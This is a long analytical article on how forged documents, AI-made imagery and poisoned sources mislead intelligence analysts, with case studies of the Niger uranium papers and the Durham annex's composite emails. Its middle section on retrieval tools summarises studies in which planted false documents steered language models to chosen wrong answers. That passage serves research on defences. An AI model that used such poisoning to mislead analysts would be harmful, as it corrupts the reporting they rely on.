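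Other forgeries imitate the company that supplies the images. An account on X used the name and logos of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite imagery, to post pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. One picture showed a real refinery with nearly identical smoke plumes pasted over it, and it is unclear whether AI made them. An endnote citing MizarVision would have looked complete. The company had warned in February that it had no accounts on X, so an analyst who checked its own channels could have found the fraud.

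Tracing a picture to its supplier does not expose a fake if the supplier's own map is wrong. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden under copied squares of fake trees on Yandex Maps, a Russian service. Pictures from other providers showed the buildings. The edit looked like simple copying and pasting, with no reported use of AI. Comparing a picture with one from an independent satellite company works against both AI-made and manually edited fakes, but during the 2026 war many companies restricted public access to their high-resolution images. This is less of a problem for governments with their own satellites than for journalists or small foreign ministries.

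At the end of July 2026, Google made such fakes easier to produce by adding a feature to Google Earth that placed AI-generated scenes over real imagery. Users created false pictures of an Iranian nuclear plant and of refugees near the Mexico–US border, and Google withdrew the feature within a day. The company said the pictures carried AI watermarks and did not appear in other people's main view of Google Earth, according to Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (2026).

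Analysts who map a front line often use footage of soldiers in a village as evidence of who holds it. Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim control of parts of Ukraine that Russian forces have not seized, according to Bern's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026).

Analysts can also make mistakes by rejecting genuine material. In March 2026, many people online mistook a real video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu joking about rumours of his death for an AI fake, and took it as proof that he was dead. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* reports that other footage of the event confirmed the video was genuine.

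### What gets lost in an automated summary

No team can read thousands of posts a day in a dozen languages, so agencies have good reason to let software sort, translate and summarise them. Suppose such a tool collects the Tehran Times post, 40 reposts, a Spanish translation, a news article saying that Iran "claims" to have destroyed a radar, and a fact-check showing that the base is in Bahrain. The duty analyst might then read: "Multiple outlets report that Iranian drones destroyed a US radar in Qatar. Some users dispute the imagery."

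The summary presents a claim as a report, 41 copies as several outlets, and a firm correction as a dispute between users. If the analyst pastes the summary into a message, another office's software may collect that message and treat it as an official source, creating circular reporting without anyone copying the message by hand.

Coordinated posting would make the problem worse. Cyabra counted 1,053 posts from the pro-Iran campaign at 07:00 UTC on 5 March and 1,191 more at 11:00. The campaign reused the same videos with nearly identical captions. A tool that ranks stories by volume would rank the subject higher twice that day. Removing duplicates helps but misses reworded copies like those the paper mills sold.

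A text summary can also leave out the evidence that would expose a fake. Cyabra found TikTok captions that seemed to contain the original instructions to the video generator. DW found a fake picture of burning oil fields with the visible mark of Google's Gemini model in one corner. An analyst looking at either post might have noticed these signs, but a summary such as "video shows Iranian strike" would omit them.

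Chatbots have made public errors when asked to check war footage. In June 2025 X's chatbot, Grok, said an AI video of missile trucks leaving a mountain was real and cited Newsweek and Reuters in support, BBC Verify found. In March 2026 it wrongly said that genuine footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, came from Pakistan or Afghanistan, according to EDMO. Grok's replies are public posts, so monitoring software can collect them alongside the footage, and a wrong answer then looks like another source.

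*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether AI summaries lose caveats, comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models described findings more broadly than the originals in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by people. Research papers state their limits more clearly than wartime posts do, so the rates do not carry over directly, but an agency summary needs to keep the same sort of qualification ("in one trial", "according to one source").

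### Tests with false documents

Many AI tools answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets an analyst see which documents an answer came from, but it also exposes the model to whatever is in the collection.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of the documents a model searches are false. They chose questions with known answers, picked a wrong answer for each and added five false texts per question to collections of millions of documents. The models gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The collections' size offered little protection because the search step gave the model only a few documents, and the false ones were written to match the question.

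The attacker in that test knew the questions in advance. Someone trying to mislead an intelligence service would have to guess them, but in a war many of the questions are obvious, such as whether a particular base was hit. The test also did not include an experienced analyst, who might find an answer odd and open the documents.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested models on a task closer to ordinary monitoring. The retrieved documents mixed correct answers with misinformation and irrelevant text, and some questions had more than one correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave all the correct answers and no false ones in only about a third of cases. Having several copies of a model debate the documents improved results, but large errors remained when false documents outnumbered true ones.

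Both experiments used general-knowledge questions and models older than those available at the end of 2026. Newer models may do better, but the weakness comes partly from the search step, which the model does not control. Neither experiment measured how often false documents mislead the tools that governments use, and the agencies have not published their own error rates.

### Official use and safeguards

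AI is in official use, but the public record shows little about how much reporting it affects. The 2024 rewrite of ICS 206-01 added rules for citing AI tools, which the 2017 version did not mention. One known use produced the mistaken report about the Chinese ship. Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, has described a plan for AI agents to sort the overnight reporting before an officer starts the day.

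The safeguards are mostly rules about disclosure and responsibility. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes staff accountable for analysis that uses AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject its output. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security reasons prevent it. They must also keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Under ICS 206-01, an analyst should cite the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution, because a different model version or prompt can produce a different summary.

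Traceability is the most useful of these rules against forgery. If each sentence of a summary links to the original post, an analyst can count the independent sources and look at the picture. A label disclosing AI assistance gives a general warning but does not identify which sentences are false.

The directive largely exempts unmodified AI tools that the public can use free on the same terms, provided that staff follow other laws and policies. Only its section on risk management still applies. An analyst who pastes public posts into a free chatbot may therefore fall outside the rule on notifying readers. ICS 206-01 still calls for a citation if the result goes into a finished product, but the analyst may be the only person who knows that the tool was used.

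## How the Niger uranium forgeries passed through US intelligence

The Niger uranium contract was a forgery, made before generative AI, in which the West African state of Niger promised to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. US agencies wrote about the contract for almost a year before anyone in Washington had a copy, so analysts there who doubted it could not examine the document itself.

Two official inquiries with access to classified files reconstructed what happened, in the presidential commission's *Case Study* and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

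### A contract arrives as text

The CIA circulated the first raw report on 15 October 2001. It came from a liaison service that the press widely identified as Italy's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The service reported that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq under a deal in negotiation since early 1999. Analysts at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Department of Energy thought the deal was possible but the report lacked detail. Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau found the report "highly suspect", mainly because they thought Niger was unlikely to make such a deal and because a French-led consortium controlled its uranium industry.

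The second report, on 5 February 2002, gave details the first lacked. It contained what the service presented as the "verbatim text" of the agreement, for 500 tons of uranium a year, and dated the signing to meetings on 5 and 6 July 2000. The details impressed analysts at the CIA and the DIA. When one CIA analyst asked about the source, the agency's operations staff replied that it was "very credible". The State Department's analysts still had doubts, and added that Iraq would be unlikely to risk a deal in which it was "bound to be caught". One of them asked whether the source could take a lie-detector test. A third report on 25 March added details of delivery.

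The contract was also consistent with some true facts. Iraq had bought uranium from Niger in the early 1980s, and reporting from 1999 showed that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was planning a visit to Niger.

A verbatim text is only a typed copy, so analysts could study the wording but not the letterhead, signatures or stamps. When the CIA asked the liaison service for more, the service had nothing to add but still judged its source reliable. In July 2004 the CIA still did not know how the service had obtained the information.

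The text contained clues to the forgery. It placed one event on Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. Two of the seven officials named across the three reports, both junior, had not held the posts described. The US embassy in Niger noticed that the report put the country's annual uranium production about 1,000 tons above the mining companies' figure. But the embassy found that the officials' names closely matched the real ones, and recommended "another hard look" at Niger's uranium sales.

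An analyst could have caught the weekday error in February 2002 by checking a calendar. The error alone would not have proved a forgery, since clerks and translators make such mistakes too. With the original, an analyst could have seen whether the error was in the contract itself.

### Testing the deal instead of the paper

On 12 February 2002 the DIA issued a paper whose title presented the uranium deal as already signed. The paper did not assess whether the reported agreement was credible. Vice President Dick Cheney read the paper and asked the CIA for its view. The CIA answered that the information came only from one foreign service's report, which lacked "crucial details".

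Without a document to examine, officials asked whether such a sale was likely. The US ambassador and a visiting American general brought up uranium with Niger's president, who assured them he wanted to keep it "in safe hands". The CIA also sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador who knew the country, to talk to former officials. Former prime minister Ibrahim Mayaki told him he knew of no contract with any rogue state. But Mayaki also said that in June 1999 a businessman had urged him to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He met the Iraqis but let the matter drop because of UN sanctions.

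Most analysts thought this lent the contract some support, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts. The CIA and DIA analysts had never expected Niger to admit to such a sale, so they gave its denials little weight. Only examining the papers themselves could have settled whether the contract was real.

Wilson later gave The Washington Post the impression that he had spotted the forgery himself by noticing that the dates and names were wrong. He had never seen the papers or the CIA's reports, and he told Senate staff that he might have "misspoken".

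### A dissent sixty pages away

The agencies wrote their National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in less than three weeks and published it on 1 October 2002. In it, they stated that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore and yellowcake, the concentrate made from that ore. The DIA had used almost the same words in a paper the month before. The officer in charge of the estimate kept uranium out of the key judgements but told colleagues, "We'll leave it in the paper for completeness."

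The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Staff rearranging the layout of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate accidentally moved this dissent into an annex on aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the passage it disputed. The bureau's analysts did not notice the move when they checked the draft. In its *Niger Conclusions*, the Senate committee found that the estimate overstated what the agencies knew when it said Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium.

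Within days the CIA was advising the White House against using the story. A draft of President Bush's Cincinnati speech said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa, but the line was removed after CIA director George Tenet telephoned the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley. The agency explained that one of the two mines was flooded, the French controlled the other, and Iraq already had a large stock of uranium. Yet on 7 October, the day of the speech, CIA staff suggested adding the words "Sought uranium from Africa" to a different White House paper. The committee attributed the agency's inconsistency partly to a misunderstanding of one analyst's views.

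### The papers reach Rome

On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist from the magazine *Panorama* gave the US embassy in Rome copies of the contract and related papers, and asked whether they were genuine. The man who had supplied them wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. The embassy showed the papers to CIA officers and learned that the 5 February report was based on them, according to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, a summary sent with the agency's chronology.

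The CIA could now have tested the text it had been using for eight months, but its officers in Rome kept no copies because the embassy was already sending the papers to the State Department.

The papers reached the State Department's intelligence bureau on 15 October. Its Iraq nuclear analyst offered copies to colleagues in other agencies and pointed out a "funky" embassy stamp. He was most suspicious of another paper in the bundle, which described a military campaign against the major world powers, supposedly organised by Niger's embassy in Rome and carried out by countries including Iraq and Iran. This paper had the same stamp as the uranium papers, so he doubted them all.

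The next day a colleague made copies available at an interagency meeting. Staff from the DIA, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy took them. None of the CIA's four representatives remembered taking copies, but the agency's inspector general later found a set that somebody had apparently picked up and filed in a vault belonging to its counterproliferation staff.

The CIA's analysts did not ask for copies of the documents because they thought they already had the verbatim text and would learn nothing new from the papers. But a verbatim text gives a contract's terms whether the contract is real or forged, and only the papers could show which this one was.

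### The speech of January 2003

The State Department's public affairs staff published a fact sheet on 19 December accusing Iraq of hiding its efforts to buy uranium from Niger. The department's intelligence bureau had asked them to call these efforts "reported", but the request arrived too late.

On 13 January 2003 the bureau's analyst emailed other agencies that the purchase agreement was probably a hoax. A CIA officer discovered only then that the agency's weapons analysts had no copies of the papers, which they received on 16 January. Two analysts noticed inconsistencies, but one said that the forgery was "not jumping out at us". The CIA sent the papers to the State Department for translation. The next day it told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, that "fragmentary reporting" on uranium from Africa was another sign that Iraq was rebuilding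 its nuclear programme. It did not mention the doubts about the papers.

President Bush gave his State of the Union address on 28 January, when the analysts had the papers but not yet a translation. He said that the British government had learned that Saddam Hussein "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". An earlier draft had stated this as something the United States itself knew. A CIA official and a White House official agreed by telephone to cite Britain because its claim was already public. Both later said they had not discussed whether the claim was credible. Tenet had received a draft of the speech but did not read it.

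The translation arrived on 7 February. According to the agency's own chronology, it did not convey "key forensic clues", meaning errors in format and grammar.

### What the inspectors found

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, asked the United States for its evidence on 6 January and received the papers on 4 February. It got the papers themselves partly by luck, because the CIA's instructions allowed officials to pass on "the information" and the officials took that as permission to hand over the papers as well. Summaries alone would have left the inspectors with the same problem as the American analysts.

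The inspectors identified the forgeries without advanced forensic methods. VOA's *ElBaradei Dismisses Allegations Iraq Tried to Import Uranium from Niger* (2003) describes how they compared the format, contents and signatures of the uranium papers with those of letters they obtained from Niger's government. They also questioned Iraqi and Nigerien officials. On 3 March they told US diplomats that the papers were forgeries, and Director General Mohamed ElBaradei announced the finding to the UN Security Council four days later. US officials had held the papers for almost four months before the inspectors received them, and the inspectors took less than a month to identify them as forgeries.

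*Case Study* lists the flaws they found. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian adds that a letter dated October 2000 was headed with the name of Niger's supreme military council, which the country had abolished in 1989, and signed with the name of a foreign minister who had left office, also in 1989. The newspaper checked his dates with a 15-second web search.

The table sorts the flaws by what a forger using current AI would need in order to avoid them. The groupings are judgements, since nobody has published a test on these papers.

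| Flaw in the papers | Could AI remove it? | What the forger would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | Yes | Nothing more |
| A Wednesday that was a Friday | Yes, and so could a calendar | To think of checking |
| Wrong foreign minister | Yes, from public sources | To give the correct date |
| Wrong titles for people and offices | Partly | Inside knowledge of junior posts |
| Out-of-date law | Probably, if the current law is online | A check, since models can cite the wrong law |
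| Faulty letterhead | Only by copying a real one | A genuine letter from the same office and period |
| Forged signatures | Only by copying real ones | Genuine signatures of the right officials |
| Odd stamps | Only by copying real ones | Genuine impressions from the right office |

AI would most help a forger avoid the mistakes that a desk analyst can find with a calendar, a dictionary and a search engine. The inspectors' comparison with genuine letters would still be useful, because a forger using an image generator without samples can only guess what a Nigerien ministry's paper looked like in 2000. The comparison would be much weaker against a forger who had genuine letters to copy.

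AI could not have changed the facts that Niger did not control its French-run mines and that one of them was flooded. A language model might have suggested a smaller, more believable quantity of uranium, and a sensible forger would have left out the document about a war against the great powers.

Intermediaries can also make a forgery more convincing without meaning to. According to the first raw report of October 2001, Nassirou Sabo, the foreign minister at the time, told an ambassador in Europe about the deal. The forged letter to the ambassador in Rome had the signature of the foreign minister from the 1980s. If the report was based on that letter, somebody corrected the name before it reached Washington, which removed one of the easiest signs of forgery. It is not publicly known whether that happened.

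### Other reports that seemed to confirm the sale

In November 2002 a French foreign ministry official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The day after the inspectors reported their finding, US officials learned that France had relied on the same forged papers, which made this a case of circular reporting across three governments.

Asking where a report came from may not reveal a shared source. In early February 2003 the CIA asked a foreign service about its information on a 1999 uranium deal, and sought confirmation that it did not come from another service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin". Censors have blacked out the service's name, so it is unclear whether it was French.

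The US Navy also reported that uranium for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. An American military officer checked the warehouse in December 2002 and saw only bales of cotton, although nobody used radiation detectors. His report did not appear until 10 February 2003. The DIA still cited the Navy report as possible evidence in March and June 2003. Nobody called the businessman who had offered to explain the shipment, although the Navy had supplied his telephone number.

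### The recall

In a brief of 11 March 2003, released in 2019 as *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the CIA wrote that it did "not dispute" the IAEA's finding, and repeated an earlier concern that Iraq might have sought uranium for a weapons programme. A month earlier, a CIA specialist on Africa had drafted a warning that the papers might be fraudulent, but managers did not publish it because they thought it strayed into policy advice.

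US forces invaded Iraq on 19 March. The CIA recalled the three original reports at the beginning of April, noting that the liaison service "may have been provided with fraudulent reporting". In an internal memo in June, the CIA told Tenet that it no longer had enough other evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. According to the committee's *Niger Conclusions*, neither the CIA nor the DIA had published a correction outside its own agency by July 2004.

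The recall of the reports came after the speech, the estimate and the start of the invasion, so it probably had little effect on the case for war. The forgery was also not the main cause of the wrong nuclear judgement, because the agencies had not treated the uranium as essential to it.

### Britain's separate claim

On 24 September 2002, two weeks before the papers reached Rome, the British government had published its own dossier, in which it claimed to have intelligence that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. After the IAEA's finding, ministers said they had other evidence. In a written answer in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, the foreign office minister Denis MacShane confirmed that the government had first directly named Niger in June 2003.

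The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found it "very odd indeed" in July 2003 that the government was still reviewing this other evidence months after publishing the claim. A year later the Butler review, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), chaired by former civil service head Lord Butler, sided with the government. Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and Britain had intelligence "from several different sources" that they wanted uranium, as the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reported. The review judged this intelligence credible, partly because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. It noted that the British government had claimed only that Iraq tried to buy uranium, and that it did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment.

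The British did not have the forged papers when they made their assessment, but the forgery could still have influenced it. The Americans did not have the papers either when they wrote their estimate, yet the forged text had already reached them through a liaison service. The number of British sources settles the matter only if each was independent of the forgery. The review's members saw secret evidence that critics did not, which is a good reason to take their judgement seriously, but outsiders cannot test it.

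*Submission to the Butler Review* (Jones and Smith, 2004), by two Labour members of Parliament, set out their grave doubts about the claim before the review reported. Part of their difficulty was that the evidence belonged to another government's intelligence service. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said that this service had briefed the IAEA shortly before ElBaradei's statement. But an IAEA spokesman told Jones in May 2004 that the agency had received nothing that appeared to be based on anything other than the forged papers. This is the most specific objection, although a short briefing might not have revealed its sources. Jones's *The Butler Review* describes her disappointment with the outcome.

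The CIA also had doubts, and raised them with the British before they published the dossier. The British replied that they had corroborating evidence, but did not share it. The New Statesman later reported that the CIA knew of the separate intelligence and doubted that as well. In the Butler review's milder account, the CIA advised caution about any suggestion that Iraq had obtained uranium but agreed that there was evidence it had tried. After the war, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched for Iraq's weapons programmes and found no evidence that the country had sought uranium abroad.

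An Iraqi envoy may have hoped to discuss uranium in 1999, but no public evidence proves it, and the July 2000 contract was forged regardless of his intentions.

### Who made the papers

No court has convicted anyone of the forgery. Public accounts trace the papers from the journalist back to Rocco Martino, a former Italian intelligence agent who sold information. Nicolò Pollari, head of Italy's military intelligence service, told a parliamentary committee that the papers came from Martino. In 2004 the Sunday Times quoted Martino as saying that a woman at Niger's embassy in Rome gave him the papers after a serving Italian officer arranged a meeting. He later said that the newspaper had misquoted him about the Italian service's role.

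Whoever sold the papers did not necessarily write them, and it is not public who did or how their text reached the liaison service. The FBI opened an inquiry in 2003 at the request of Senator Jay Rockefeller, so the Senate committee did not examine the papers' origin. An FBI official later said that the first investigation had found no sign that a foreign government was involved, but agents had not interviewed Martino. The bureau reopened the case in 2005.

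The motive is equally uncertain. Some US officials told VOA in March 2003 that the deal could have been a scam for quick money, and the price asked in Rome fits that. One intelligence source suggested the aim was to embarrass France, which ran the mines and opposed the war. In The New Yorker, Seymour Hersh reported a former CIA officer's story that retired colleagues had forged the papers in late summer 2002 to trap Cheney's circle. That date does not fit the record, because the forged text had reached the CIA months earlier.

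## Forgeries assembled from stolen genuine documents

UN inspectors exposed the Niger papers by comparing them with genuine letters, which showed that the forger had got names, titles and stamps wrong. A composite, a forgery assembled from pieces of genuine documents, would pass much of that comparison. For example, a hostile service could steal the mailboxes of ten people at a research institute, copy a paragraph from one person's email, put a colleague's name on it and add a sentence of its own. The colleague exists, the events in the paragraph happened on the right days, and the writing sounds like somebody from that institute. An analyst who checks the email fact by fact will confirm nearly all of it, and may then trust the added sentence too.

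Only the author's name and the added sentence are false, and public information is unlikely to expose either. To detect them, the analyst needs the genuine emails, which only the victims and the thieves have. A victim may not want to hand over private correspondence, and the analyst may not be free to explain why the emails matter.

The best-documented recent case concerns two emails in a classified annex to John Durham's report on how the FBI came to investigate links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. Attorney General William Barr assigned Durham the inquiry in 2019. Durham finished the 29-page annex in May 2023, and Senator Chuck Grassley published a declassified version on 31 July 2025. The emails date from July 2016, years before language models could write convincing correspondence, and nobody has reported any use of AI.

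### The Benardo emails

The supposed author was Leonard Benardo, who oversaw work on Russia and its neighbours at the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making body funded mainly by George Soros. The Washington Examiner's *How Soros is entangled in the Russiagate scheme* quotes both texts. In the first, dated 25 July, "Julie" predicts a "long-term affair to demonize" Putin and Trump, and the writer adds that the FBI will later "put more oil into the fire". In the second, dated 27 July, the writer says Hillary Clinton has approved Julie's idea about Trump and Russian hackers, which should distract people from "her own missing email". Durham took Julie to be Julianne Smith, a foreign policy adviser to the Clinton campaign.

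The United States got the Benardo emails from stolen Russian files, not from Benardo's mailbox. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had stolen correspondence from American institutions and written reports about it. Another country's service, which most accounts identify as Dutch, then stole the SVR's files and shared them with the United States. emptywheel's *How John Durham and Chuck Grassley Covered Up Getting Ass-Handed by Russia* (2025), a blog post very hostile to Durham, counts ten steps between a conversation in Washington and an FBI analyst's desk, including a translation into Russian and another back into English. One of the Benardo texts reached the Americans as part of a draft SVR report, without the server signature that might have confirmed where a real email came from.

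This route also made the material more persuasive, because people expect a forger to send a forgery to its target, and these texts came from files the Russians were apparently trying to keep secret. But the SVR's officers could have embellished their reports to impress their superiors, or discovered the intrusion and planted material for the intruders to find.

### How Durham's office tested them

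Investigators obtained and searched emails from the Open Society Foundations and other think tanks that Russia had hacked. They found neither of the two messages, according to Pentchoukov (2025) in *Declassified Report Sheds New Light on ‘Clinton Plan’ Emails*, an Epoch Times report, but they did find fragments of the same wording in genuine emails, attachments and documents.

The most important match was with an email that Tim Maurer, a cybersecurity expert at the Carnegie Endowment, another hacked think tank, wrote on 25 July. He was commenting on an article about who had broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers. Durham wrote that Maurer's language was "identical" to language in the Benardo email of the same date.

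An analyst who searched only for the wording would have found it in a genuine email from the right week and might have recorded the Benardo text as corroborated. The match is actually evidence of forgery, because someone other than Benardo wrote those words.

The investigators also had more than one version of the same message. DiResta's *From Russian Interference to Revisionist Innuendo* (2025), in Lawfare, describes versions with different wording and with sentences in different places. emptywheel's *Russia's Useful Idiom* (2025) argues that somebody altered the 25 July email to add a line about the Olympics. That version appears in the draft SVR report, which attributes to Smith a plan to raise Trump's ties to Putin to the level of "the Olympics scandal". Real emails also go through drafts, but this added line supports the plan described in the Russian report.

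The names and dates do not match well either. The SVR report calls the adviser "Julianna", the first email "Julie" and the later one "Julia". The report has Clinton approving the plan on 26 July, but the only email that mentions her approval is dated 27 July. emptywheel suspects that the Russian officers discussed inventing such a story before they claimed to have found the email that supports it. Censors have removed so many dates from the annex that nobody outside government can establish which came first.

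### Benardo's answers and the analysts' view

Durham's team showed the emails to Benardo on 21 May 2021. He said they did not look familiar, he did not know who "Julie" was, and he would not have written "oil into the fire". He also said that, to the best of his recollection, he had not drafted them. But he thought the last sentence of one, about things being "ghastly" for US–Russian relations, sounded like something he would have said.

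A composite would produce this reaction, because one sentence could be Benardo's and the rest somebody else's. But he might have reacted in much the same way to a genuine email he had forgotten after five years, and he had good reason to distance himself from it. His denial is therefore weaker evidence than the Maurer match, which does not depend on anyone's memory.

Some of the analysts and intelligence officers Durham's team interviewed considered the emails "likely authentic" and believed the Russians had hacked Benardo. Others thought the Russians might have fabricated or altered them. The first view was reasonable for anyone who had not seen Maurer's email, because Russia had broken into these institutions and the campaign was talking about Trump and Russia. Smith's genuine messages from those days suggest she was involved. On 25 July she asked contacts whether anyone was investigating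 the hack, and two days later she was collecting signatures for a letter condemning Trump's comments on NATO.

These messages do not show that Clinton approved a plan to distract voters. The Democrats had disclosed the hack in June, so an SVR officer could have learned from newspapers that they were blaming Russia and linking the hack to Trump. According to emptywheel, a heavily redacted passage of the annex indicates that in 2017 the CIA still judged that the SVR report and at least some of the emails were not fabrications.

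The "best assessment" of Durham's office was that both emails were "a composite of several emails" that Russian hackers had stolen from think tanks. Durham did not use the word forgery, but a message that puts Maurer's sentences under Benardo's name is a forgery by any ordinary standard.

Durham could not establish whether the Clinton plan described in the Russian material was genuine, partly true, exaggerated or invented. Clinton told his team in May 2022 that the information "looked like Russian disinformation", and her campaign chair, John Podesta, called it "ridiculous". Jake Sullivan, the senior policy adviser, accepted that the campaign had focused on Trump and Russia but denied that it wanted to distract from the investigation of Clinton's emails. Durham noted that a campaign's plan to spread negative claims about an opponent would not in itself be a crime.

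### What officials and critics took from the annex

The Department of Justice released three statements with the annex. Attorney General Pamela Bondi referred to "possible coordination" between the Clinton campaign and the Obama administration. CIA director John Ratcliffe said with much more certainty that the intelligence exposed "a coordinated plan to prevent and destroy Donald Trump's presidency". FBI director Kash Patel called the affair a hoax and a fraud on the public. None of the three mentioned that Durham had judged the central emails to be composites. In September 2020, as director of national intelligence, Ratcliffe had told senators that US intelligence agencies did not know whether the Russian claim was accurate.

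Grassley's narrower criticism of the FBI was that officials had buried the reports "whether true or false". CIA director John Brennan had thought the information important enough to brief President Obama on it on 3 August 2016, and the CIA referred it to the FBI in early September. Durham found that the FBI "appears to have dismissed" it without taking any step to confirm or disprove it. Grassley also made much broader claims. He told Fox News that the reports were evidence of either a Clinton conspiracy or Russian disinformation, as The Federalist's *Grassley* (2025) recounts. In the Senate he described the annex as intelligence suggesting that the campaign had "fabricated the Trump-Russia narrative", according to the Congressional Record (2025). The journalist Matt Taibbi treated the question as closed, writing in *No Doubt Left* that the Russia investigation was a cover-up for Clinton.

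DiResta replies that the emails cannot explain the Trump–Russia investigation, because the FBI opened it on 31 July 2016 after a tip from Australia about a Trump adviser. The FBI assessed the Russian material in 2016 and 2020 and found it probably not credible. The Open Society Foundations denied helping to orchestrate an FBI investigation and called the claim an "outrageous falsehood" based on Russian disinformation. DiResta also argues that Durham would have published the emails in his main report if they had been good evidence. This argument is less convincing, because the main report did discuss the alleged plan and the source of the emails was secret.

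The textual evidence supports the critics' view of the emails. It also supports Grassley's complaint that the FBI did too little, because the bureau judged the material without making the comparison that later exposed it. In 2016 the hacked think tanks could have supplied their emails, and people's memories were fresh. Nine years later, officials could still present the texts to the public as proof of a plot. The Justice Department was still investigating Trump's opponents in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas* (2026). It is not clear how much that investigation relies on the annex.

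### The document about Loretta Lynch

Benardo's name also appeared in an earlier Russian document. During the 2016 primaries the FBI received a supposed SVR analysis of an email from Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who then chaired the Democratic National Committee, to Benardo. According to the document, Attorney General Loretta Lynch had privately assured a senior Clinton campaign official that the investigation of Clinton's private email server would not go too far. Wasserman Schultz and Benardo denied knowing each other.

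Anchorage Daily News' *A dubious Russian document influenced the FBI's handling of the Clinton probe* (2017), a reprint of a Washington Post story, reports that the document played a key role in FBI director James Comey's decisions. In July 2016, Comey announced the end of the Clinton investigation without involving the Justice Department. CBS News sources confirmed the Post's account, according to KFBK's *FBI Had Documents on Russian Election Rigging, But Were They Fake* (2017). Both reports relied on unnamed officials, so how much the document influenced Comey is uncertain.

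In August, a month after Comey's announcement, the FBI concluded that the document was unreliable. But the document could have influenced Comey even if he doubted it, because its publication would have made an announcement by Lynch look corrupt.

It is not known whether this document was a composite, an invention or a garbled account of a real exchange. The analysis described the supposed email without reproducing it, so investigators had no wording to compare with stolen mail. In a memo, FBI lawyer Tricia Anderson noted that Wasserman Schultz might have exaggerated to reassure worried donors, that the Russian authors might have added opinions, and that translators might have introduced errors.

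Durham later used the Russian documents as grounds to seek access to Benardo's emails, according to a New York Times investigation included in a House Judiciary Committee (2023) hearing record. A federal judge twice refused to order access because the documents were weak evidence. Durham then used a grand jury's powers to demand material from Benardo and his employer, and they complied. Genuine emails from Benardo's organisation and others helped to show that the messages under his name were false.

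### A Soviet supplement to a real US Army manual

Soviet forgers worked from genuine American documents decades earlier. The US Army had a real field manual, FM 30-31, on intelligence in operations supporting friendly governments against insurgents, and a real supplement, FM 30-31A. In the 1970s a "Supplement B" appeared, first in Turkey and later in the Spanish and Italian press. It had the signature of General William Westmoreland, the Army's former chief of staff, and instructed American officers to provoke violence in allied countries whose governments were too passive about communism. In 1980 the CIA told the House Intelligence Committee that the supplement was a Soviet forgery, but some writers still treat it as genuine.

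The forgers copied the format and numbering of a real series, and a reader who looked up FM 30-31 would have found that it existed. But the Army could check the supplement against its own records of what it had issued. Private emails have no central register, and a missing email proves less than a missing manual because people delete their mail. The Soviet forgery also reached the public through newspapers, where the US government could deny it. Officials kept the Benardo emails secret for years, and few of the people who could have exposed them knew they existed.

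### What language models add

A language model could have removed several flaws from the Benardo emails. It would probably have changed "put more oil into the fire" to "add fuel to the fire", used one name for Julie throughout, and reworded Maurer's sentences so that a search for identical phrases found nothing. But it could not have placed a copy in Benardo's sent mail, and he would still not have known a person named in the emails.

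Once the borrowed wording is gone, an investigator might use an authorship test, which compares the disputed text with writing known to be by the supposed author. These tests measure habits that writers seldom notice, such as how often they use "of" or "which", how they punctuate and how long their sentences are. General AI-text detectors only estimate whether a machine wrote a text, so they would not expose a composite that a person had edited by hand.

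*Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used authorship tests to measure how well language models could imitate the writing styles of more than 400 real people, given a few samples from each. The models came reasonably close in news writing and email but struggled with the informal style of blogs and forum posts. The email result matters most for forged correspondence, and a forger with a stolen mailbox would have far more than a few samples.

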